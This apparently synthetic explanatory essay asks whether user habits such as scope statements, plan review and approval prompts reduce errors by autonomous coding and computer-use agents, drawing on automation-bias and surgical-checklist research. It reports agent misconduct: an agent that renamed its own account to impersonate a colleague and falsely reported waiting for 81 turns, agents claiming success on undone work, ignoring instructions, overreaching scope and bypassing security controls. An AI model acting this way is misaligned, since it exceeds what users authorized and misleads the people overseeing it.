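# Do user delegation habits reduce errors by autonomous software agents?

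## What counts as a delegation habit, and what counts as an agent error

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex change software on a programmer's behalf, and general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw also search folders, write documents and send email. The user describes a task in ordinary language and the agent decides how to do it. This discretion is the main reason to delegate, but it also leads to many errors. The agent may delete the wrong file, ignore a rule, or report success on work it never did.

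People who use agents are often advised to prevent errors by writing a clear brief, setting limits, reading the plan, approving risky actions and checking the result. A delegation habit is a practice like these that a user follows regularly when handing over work, chiefly before the agent starts. Such a habit can feel prudent without reducing errors, and testing whether it reduces them requires some agreement on what an error is and how to count one.

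### How a request becomes a series of actions

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own toward a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes tools that only complete a line of code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts of an agent the model and the harness. The model is a language model that selects actions. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input text, carries out the selected actions and keeps track of the results.

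Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The harness combines the request with a list of available tools and the project's instruction file (often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), which the agent reads at the start of every task. The model reads this combined text and proposes one action, such as searching for the word "password". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and proposes the next action, such as opening a file, editing a line or running the tests. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing report instead of another action. The user doesn't need to be present at any point. When the request leaves something out, the model guesses, and later steps build on that guess.

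Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom usually appeared much later. Only 13 of the 95 faults entered at the stage where someone sets the goal, constraints and permissions, so the early timing alone is weak evidence for putting more effort into the brief. Most of the other faults were the agents' own wrong decisions or fabrications during the work. Most of the tasks were benchmark questions with fixed wording, so the proportion of faults that enter at the briefing stage could be quite different for ordinary users' vaguer requests.

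A user can step in before, during and after the agent's work. The user states the task in a brief, which may include a scope statement, a sentence specifying which objects the agent may and may not change. Access limits determine what the agent can reach. Many agents also support plan review, in which they write out their proposed steps for the user to read, edit or approve before they act. While the agent works, the software can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action. It can also apply a standing rule, a permission (allow, ask or never) that the user set in advance for a class of actions. Some products use a permission checker, a separate model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. At the end, the user can inspect the finished work.

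Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers described configuring the agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it run and reviewing its output. Practice varied a lot. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) group much the same work into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

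The user sees something different at each of these points of intervention, so they are not interchangeable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a person who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a low-level argument error, which is a wrong value passed to a command. For example, a user might approve a plan to remove old test accounts, and the agent might then run the command on the live customer database.

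### Failing, misbehaving and overstepping

An agent can fail at the task, so that the login page still rejects valid passwords. It can do the task in an unwanted way, such as repairing the page without running the tests the user asked for. It can also act out of scope by taking an action the user's task did not authorize, such as deleting a colleague's unfinished work while repairing the page. An out-of-scope action counts as an error even if it causes no harm.

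Wang and colleagues formalize this by writing a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the outcome the user wants, *I* is the set of conditions that must keep holding, *A* is the set of authorized actions and *B* is the budget. An agent completes the task if *G* holds in the final state. It does so compliantly only if every action it took also belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* held wherever they applied. A run can therefore pass the usual success test and still contain a scope error.

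The agent in their running example failed on both counts. Working in a simulated software company, it had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the repository or started the server. It also never restored the account name, and a user who noticed only that the server was missing would not have known to check the name.

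In practice, it is harder to separate out-of-scope actions from permitted actions done in an unwanted way. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. The students rated its success at 3.70 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65, and all 20 objected that it had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret and treat it as a response to unauthorized action. But the task description included sending the email, and one student acknowledged having told the agent to send it. On a strict reading, the action was in scope, and the students objected to how the agent carried it out. A better example of overstepping is from another task, in which the agent wrote a schedule file to disk, surprising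 eight students but doing no damage.

The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat out-of-scope actions on harmless requests as a problem of authorization, not ability. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. Of these episodes, 38.33% involved violation of an explicit constraint, 17.82% involved faulty code, and 10.20% involved self-initiated overreach (an episode could have more than one label). Constraint violations and faulty code occurred in the same session less often than expected by chance. Better programming ability alone would therefore not resolve many of these complaints.

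### Exposure, catching and severity

A habit can reduce harm by making the agent attempt fewer wrong actions, or by making it likelier that someone stops them. The exposure rate is the share of tasks in which an agent attempts a wrong or out-of-scope action. The catch rate is the share of those attempts that a person or a safeguard stops or corrects in time. Together they give the measure that matters to the user:

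**errors that take effect = exposure rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The result is a share of tasks and assumes at most one attempt per task. If an agent makes several attempts at a task, the result has to be calculated as a share of attempts instead.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides empirical support for keeping the two factors apart. The study compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see.

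In this example, which uses invented numbers, a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks. When staff use no special habits, the agent attempts a wrong action in 10% of the tasks, and staff catch half of those attempts. One habit, adding a scope statement to each request, lowers the rate of wrong attempts to 6%. Another habit, reading every changed file before accepting the work, raises the share that staff catch to 70%.

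| Habit (all figures invented) | Exposure rate | Catch rate | Wrong attempts | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Scope statement | 6% | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Reading every changed file | 10% | 70% | 100 | 30 |
| Both | 6% | 70% | 60 | 18 |

Either habit alone leaves 30 errors, but the scope statement takes a sentence per task, whereas the reading takes attention on all 1,000 tasks and stops working when the reader is tired. The last row holds only if the habits do not interfere with each other. If the scope statement mainly removes blunders that anybody would spot, the remaining 60 attempts will be harder to catch. A 55% catch rate would then leave 27 errors rather than 18.

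The formula gives a stray file and an erased database the same weight, so severity needs a separate measure. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) score each run twice, once for how far the agent went past the user's mandate and once for the consequences. In real use, Tang and colleagues found that the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of their 16,118 episodes, while 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. A habit could therefore halve the total number of errors without preventing any of those 11.

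### What users report, and what they do about it

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities concerned with AI. From these posts they built a taxonomy called MANDATE, with 23 categories of failure in seven groups, and used a language model to label the posts. They found 6,623 separate failure instances in 4,367 posts. They left out pure limits of ability, such as an agent that cannot solve a coding problem, so MANDATE mostly covers unwanted conduct and overstepping.

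In the largest category, 15.4% of the 6,623 instances, the agent kept running or consuming resources without making progress. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of instances, departed from the expected or approved course in 11.5%, and expanded the task's scope without authorization in 7.5%. It took consequential actions without asking in 4.2% and bypassed a security control in 1.3%.

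None of these figures is an error rate. The 13.0% means that 13 of every 100 reported failures were ignored instructions. We don't know how many instructions agents ignore per 100 tasks, because nobody counted the tasks. Dividing 4,367 by 163,487 doesn't give an error rate either, since the posts that describe no failure include tutorials, announcements and opinions, and so can't be counted as successful runs. People also post about what they noticed and what annoyed them, and the labelling model missed about a third of the failures in a validation sample.

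Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, so they could check how well the Reddit reports reflect experience. The Reddit and survey rankings of failures were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.031, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, but 13 of the 16 survey participants who judged that category had experienced it. Trends in shares are also easy to misread. On Reddit, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions shrank from 31.43% of reports to 20.65%. Over much of the same period, constraint violations grew as a share of episodes in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, while total episodes per user message fell.

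In the survey, run in July and August 2026, 73 participants first tried to recall a failure unaided, and only 36 came up with a specific one. Each then read short scenarios for five of the categories and judged how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants rated more severe failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing security controls had an estimated mean severity of 4.24 out of 5, and only 5 of the 17 participants who rated it said they had experienced it.

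These are expectations, and nobody tested whether participants would have noticed the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to spot than those who only found it plausible, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the correlation. But if the ratings are even roughly right, users are least likely to catch the most severe errors, and an average catch rate overstates how well protected they are.

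The participants also described what they had done, or would do, after each failure. The most common remedy was changing the instructions, at 36%, ahead of changing permissions and checking manually. People who had experienced a failure tended to choose instructions and checking, while those who only imagined it were more likely to propose new permissions. One participant, whose agent had exceeded its task, discarded the changes and redid the fix by hand. They then began stating scope boundaries explicitly, a habit meant to limit exposure to errors, and reading the record of changes instead of trusting the agent's summary, a habit meant to catch them.

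The survey did not measure whether any of this worked. Rewriting an instruction takes little effort, which may be enough to explain its popularity. But it may not help when an agent ignores the instructions it already has, which was the second most common complaint on Reddit.

### What would show that a habit works

Showing that a habit reduces errors requires, at minimum, comparing similar tasks with and without it. If a user starts writing longer briefs in March and sees fewer errors in June, the cause may be a better model that arrived in May. The comparison should count errors, preferably separating exposure from catching, and also count useful work lost. Lost work matters because a user could prevent all out-of-scope changes by having the agent do nothing, or achieve a perfect catch rate by refusing every request.

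Yan (2026) gives an example of such a test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan analyzed data from 113 people without software backgrounds, each of whom supervised an agent under one of three permission designs. Everyone went through the same simulated day of 18 agent actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 overreached. Yan recorded the share of overreaching actions each design blocked and the share of required actions it allowed. Since all participants faced the same seven overreaching actions, only the number caught could vary. A test of briefing habits would instead need an agent whose behavior could change according to what the user wrote.

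Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least, so a sense of control is weak evidence of protection. A sense of having checked carefully is not much better evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. Users may also miss silent defects, which are errors in finished work that pass the checks they can see.

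No published trial appears to have assigned ordinary users to different briefing habits and counted the real harm that followed. The available evidence comes from interviews, surveys and simulations involving users, from tests of agents given scripted requests with no user present, and from older fields such as aviation and medicine. Tests without users can measure exposure quite precisely, but only for wording that the experimenters chose, and they cannot show whether a person would have caught the error. The older research draws on decades of observing people at work, but most of those people were briefing other people or supervising much simpler machines.

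## What research on supervising automation found

People supervised automatic machinery for decades before they handed work to language models. Researchers call this supervisory control. Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* traces its history from the late 1950s, when computers took over continuous adjustments, such as keeping a tank at a set level, and the workers who had made them by hand began watching instead. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor plans the work, instructs or "teaches" the computer, monitors the result, intervenes if something goes wrong and learns from the experience. A pilot who programs a flight computer is teaching it in this sense, and so is a programmer who writes a brief for a coding agent.

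Most delegation habits are part of planning and teaching, but most of the experiments studied monitoring and intervening. The experimenters usually programmed the machine's failures in advance, so the failures occurred whatever participants did beforehand. They therefore fixed the exposure rate in the earlier formula and measured the catch rate.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provided the usual vocabulary for describing how much of a task a machine does. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. In selecting an action, for instance, a machine at a low level only lists options. At a higher level it picks one and acts unless the person vetoes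 it, and at the highest level it acts alone. The stages are fairly independent, so a hospital system might diagnose a patient automatically and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor.

The earlier example of a login page that rejects valid passwords fits this model as follows.

| Stage | What the coding agent does | A habit that returns part of the stage to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the project and reads files | Naming the files to read |
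| Analyzing it | Concludes that a faulty comparison rejects the passwords | Asking for a diagnosis before any fix |
| Selecting an action | Decides to rewrite the comparison | Plan review |
| Carrying it out | Edits the file and runs the tests | Approval prompts |

Without supervision, the agent operates at a high level of automation in all four stages. Plan review lowers that level only in the third stage. A user who reads the plan still depends on the agent for the search and the diagnosis, and a plan based on a wrong diagnosis can look sensible. A scope statement is harder to place because it limits the actions the agent may choose from without making the agent less autonomous. This issue rarely came up with cockpit and control-room systems because their engineers had already decided what the machine could do.

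The model describes a division of labor better than it predicts what people will do. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained, artificial situations. Almost all the experiments below took place in such situations.

### Bainbridge's ironies

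The best-known argument about supervising automation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considered factories and aircraft in which a computer handled normal operation and a person stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving the operators to watch the machine and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

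Both tasks become harder once the machine does the rest. Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and set the process swinging back and forth. Taking over also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which someone responding to a sudden alarm has had no time to develop. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it.

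Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changed. Plants commonly tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without taking in what they mean. A habit of checking can therefore produce a complete record even if the person noticed nothing.

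If a company installs a computer because it makes faster and more accurate decisions than a person, even an attentive operator cannot verify those decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if an operator must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until nobody can correct it.

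*Ironies of Automation* is a brief argument based on other people's studies, and Bainbridge did not test it experimentally. One study it cites, a 1980 experiment by Ephrath, is evidence against simply checking more. Performance was worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Complacency and automation bias

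Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the claim about watching. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

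After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, and it appeared only when people had other work to do. When monitoring was the sole task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The participants were therefore able to spot malfunctions, but those with other work had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

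Experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes 80 students who each performed eight simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid stayed silent at six of the 100 events and gave a wrong recommendation at another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

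The aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. Researchers call such a miss an omission error. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong directive despite contrary evidence. The aided students made 3.92 of a possible six commission errors, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Omission and commission errors together make up what Skitka's group named automation bias.

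The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Much of that loss came from wrong directives, which the unaided students never received. The aid is worth keeping if only total errors matter, but it might not be if the 12 failures included the dangerous ones.

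Students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in its reliability does not explain these errors. A reduced sense of responsibility may better explain them. Students who reported on the questionnaire that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission). Telling people that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to prevent errors if they also feel that checking is the system's job.

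*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the user follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the user knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. A programmer who accepts a code change unread shows the weak form. One who reads the change, sees a problem and assumes the agent knows better shows the strong form. Making changes easier to read might help the first programmer but would probably do little for the second.

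### What happens as machines do more

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage or also took over a later stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means an outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

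| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload as participants felt it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation thus improved routine performance but worsened recovery. The effect on awareness is less certain. Five experiments found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found that it increased. Workload results also conflicted. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, but the analysts saw no sign that results differed in the few experiments with experts.

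The trade-off looked sharpest where machines moved from analyzing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these, automation's correlation with routine performance was 0.68 and its correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The individual results suggest that only two of the six measured recovery, so the second correlation is weak evidence. The proposed explanation is that people understand and remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves. An agent that chooses and applies a bug fix is selecting actions, which makes it riskier in this respect than a chatbot that only explains the bug.

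The analysts advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over, and they found no intermediate degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks. However, their measure of recovery assumes that the automation breaks down completely and the person then does the work by hand. A coding agent that stops working is easy to notice. It is more worrying when an agent continues confidently in the wrong direction, and the user's awareness then matters more than the ability to take over. The evidence on awareness is the weaker part of the meta-analysis.

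### Delegating at a chosen level of detail

Miller and Parasuraman's delegation interfaces, described in a 2007 paper, let the operator decide, task by task, how much to specify. They work somewhat like a sports team's playbook. The operator can call a named play and leave the details to the machine, add constraints to the play, or spell out each movement. This is closer to briefing an agent than anything else in the older research.

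Parasuraman, Miller and other researchers had already tested a simple version with RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag between teams of simulated robots. Each participant supervised up to eight robots. Ready-made plays made missions shorter and more successful when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense. In a separate experiment, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although their workload rose slightly. In another, flexible interfaces improved performance over ones that fixed the level of detail when participants supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight.

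These experiments measured how well and how quickly participants won a game. They did not count unauthorized actions, so they are evidence that choosing one's level of detail helps get work done, but little evidence about whether it prevents harm. The benefit was lost at eight robots, which could matter to people who run many agents at once, because someone with too little time to use the extra control may gain nothing from it.

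### Training, reminders and a second pair of eyes

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a way to reduce complacency. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses. These participants later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did, but still not all of it. The participants who followed a wrong recommendation tended to be those who had checked least, though poor checking did not always lead to an error.

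Skitka's second experiment used the same flight simulation and a similarly flawed aid to compare several simpler remedies in 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some students were told only that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group was told to verify and was also given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

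| Instruction | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify directives | 3.84 |
| You must verify directives | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the version with the explanation made a statistically clear difference; the order to verify alone and the word on the screen did not. Students given the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the ordinary instruction, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, perhaps because there was no directive to prompt the students to check.

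The pairs did no better than students working alone. Participants missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the lack of any improvement is striking. One reason may be that the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, and another that both members of a pair watched the same display with the same aid. They may also have relied on each other. Skitka had considered this possibility beforehand, citing an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a detection task as people working alone. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same pattern for pairs and for training. Skitka's NASA report mentions a parallel simulator study in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias.

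Another possible remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tried this with airline pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But that comparison came after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

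Students responded better to accountability than the pilots did. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability removed the difference. Students have little at stake in such tasks unless an experimenter gives them a stake, whereas professional pilots are responsible for their aircraft every working day. Developers who already answer for the code they release may be more like the pilots, in which case reminding them of their responsibility would help little.

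### What carries over to software agents

*AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents. The comparison is reasonable for the humans, but the machines are very different. Skitka's flight aid could fail only by staying silent or giving a wrong directive, and participants had a handful of buttons to respond with. A coding agent interprets open-ended language and can run almost any command the computer accepts. It can misread the task, ignore a rule or do something nobody thought to forbid.

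Complacency should also occur with software agents, because it depends on how people divide their attention rather than on the type of machine. In the 1993 experiments, it appeared when people had competing work and the automation's reliability stayed constant. Competing work is normal in delegation, since people usually hand over a task so they can do something else. An agent's reliability may vary from task to task, but users often can't see the variation, so it is unlikely to keep them alert. Resolving to watch the agent is therefore weak protection against complacency.

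Simple reminders will probably work poorly for agent users too. The word "Verify" appeared beside correct and incorrect directives alike, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness. An explanation of specific errors worked better for Skitka's students and might work better for agent users, but that is an untested guess.

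The finding about pairs applies only partly to software agents. A colleague who reviews a finished code change later, with no competing task, is better placed to catch errors than a co-pilot doing multiplication. But two people who both rely on the agent's summary share a source of error, much as Skitka's pairs did.

Training on failures is harder to adapt to agents. Bainbridge noted that no simulator can reproduce unknown faults, so training for them has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. This limitation is much more serious for agents. A trainer could expose users to a deleted file or a false report of success, but users report many other failures, and a new model may fail differently from the last one. Exposure to failures could still strengthen the habit of checking, but whether it does so for users of agents is unknown.

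The laboratory error rates should not carry over to software agents, and it is unclear whether they are too high or too low. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at gauges that were always right. An agent's user may have to read hundreds of lines of code, and the easiest thing to consult is the agent's own report, so silent defects could be much harder to catch than a wrong directive. On the other hand, a programmer can usually take an hour, run tests and undo the change, whereas the students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while also steering an aircraft.

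Losing manual skill is less urgent for programmers than it was for control room operators, because few programmers must take over within seconds. Losing the knowledge needed to judge an agent's work could matter more over the years. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Programmers who learned their trade before agents existed may now be in a similar position to those earlier operators.

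*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concluded that when a system is much more capable than its user, the user may intervene more than necessary and make the results worse. In that case, a habit that prompts more corrections will stop some good actions along with the bad ones. Counting every intervention as a prevented error would therefore be a mistake, particularly on tasks that the agent does better than its user.

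The older experiments provide much less evidence on whether a better brief leads an agent to attempt fewer wrong actions. RoboFlag comes closest, but its robots carried out each play as programmed, so they could not misunderstand it or decide to do something extra, as a coding agent can. Research on people briefing other people, including the checklist trials in medicine, involves recipients who can also misunderstand or disregard what they are told.

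## Checklists and briefings in medicine, aviation and the military

Before dangerous work, surgical teams routinely confirm the patient's identity, airline crews confirm the position of the wing flaps, and army commanders explain what an operation is meant to achieve. Medical studies have counted real injuries and deaths, which the automation experiments did not. The results conflict. Complications fell sharply after one group of hospitals adopted a surgical checklist, but barely changed when a whole province did so.

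### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anesthesia, just before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At the second point, everyone gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The surgeon describes the critical steps and expected blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

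Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle and Toronto and a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward, counting deaths and major complications in the hospital for up to 30 days. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%, and no single hospital accounted for the result.

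Haynes and colleagues compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, with no control group of hospitals. They decided against assigning the checklist to some operating rooms at random because its use would have spread to the others. They kept the study under a year so that slow improvements in surgery could not explain much of the change.

Better use of antibiotics plausibly explains part of the improvement. The share of patients who received them correctly rose from 56% to 83%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Three hospitals had to start giving the drugs in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were frequent, a change that does not require reading anything aloud.

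At one hospital in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after the checklist was introduced, even though staff completed all six measured safety steps about as often as before (for 94.1% of patients before and 94.2% after). Better teamwork may explain the drop, since the checklist required formal team briefings, which none of the eight hospitals had held before. The Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them, may also explain it. The overall improvement remained after Haynes and colleagues adjusted for whether an observer was in the room, but staff trained for the study could have been more careful even when no observer was present.

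### The Ontario mandate

From July 2010, Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
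| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Source of the complication count | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative health records |
| Evidence that staff used the checklist | Six safety steps recorded per patient | Hospitals' own compliance reports |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death after hospitals adopted the checklist were 0.91 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may have reduced the odds of death by as much as a fifth, or not at all. The interval rules out a reduction close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

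Some of the difference comes from the patients. In Ontario, 61% of the operations were outpatient procedures and about a fifth were eye surgery, which few patients die from regardless of what the team does. A fairer comparison is with the four hospitals in high-income countries in the earlier study. Deaths there fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either, but complications fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario may have had a similar fall in complications that was missing from its records. Before the checklist, those records showed surgical-site infections after only 0.61% of operations, a tenth of the rate Haynes and colleagues found, and Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that administrative data are a poor way to count complications.

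Poor compliance is another explanation. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial that accompanied the study, excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If staff ticked the boxes without going through the items, the study mostly measured the effect of filling in the form. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after a similar mandate, teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Among patients whose teams completed it, the odds of death fell to 0.23 times their earlier level, but they did not fall among the rest. However, teams are more likely to skip steps when a patient is bleeding to death, so the sickest patients may have ended up in the incomplete group. Urbach and colleagues think this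 selection probably explains much of the difference.

Weak study designs may also partly explain the earlier successes. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomized trial had shown the surgical checklist to work, and that hospitals are more likely to publish their results when those results improve. In their own data, six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more, so a report from any one of the six would have looked like a success. Many other studies of the checklist were not randomized either. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, all of which used before-and-after, cohort or longitudinal designs.

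The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison. Longwoods, a Canadian healthcare publisher, carried a response from checklist supporters who objected to the study's method and feared that its publication would harm patients. One of them had helped hospitals across Canada adopt the checklist, so they knew the subject well but were hardly neutral.

Changes in teamwork may also explain much of the improvement credited to the checklist. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational program. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks, from before the operation until discharge. An effect of teamwork would account for the hospital where complications fell although the measured steps stayed the same.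 This remains a conjecture because neither Haynes nor Urbach varied the training and the checklist separately. The two studies do establish that a mandate with near-perfect reported compliance can leave outcomes almost unchanged.

### How pilots complete a checklist without checking

Aviation gives a closer view of what people do while they appear to follow a checklist. Pilots usually set up the aircraft from memory, then use the checklist to verify their work. One pilot reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and replies with its position. Ideally, this catches lapses of memory and ensures that a second person checks every setting.

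For *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener watched 42 airline crews on 72 flights without telling them what the observation was about. They saw crews take shortcuts that would still have left the checklist sounding complete to a listener. Some pilots took out the checklist card at night but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the items from memory. In some cockpits, the pilot reading the list never looked up from it, and the pilot answering often gave the correct reply at once without looking at the control. In other cases, one pilot called out several items in a row and the other then answered them all together.

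The most serious example is Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed just after takeoff from Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. But the voice recorder had captured the correct reply to the flaps item on the checklist, "fifteen, fifteen, green light." Investigators found that the reply came less than a second after the question, which left little time to check.

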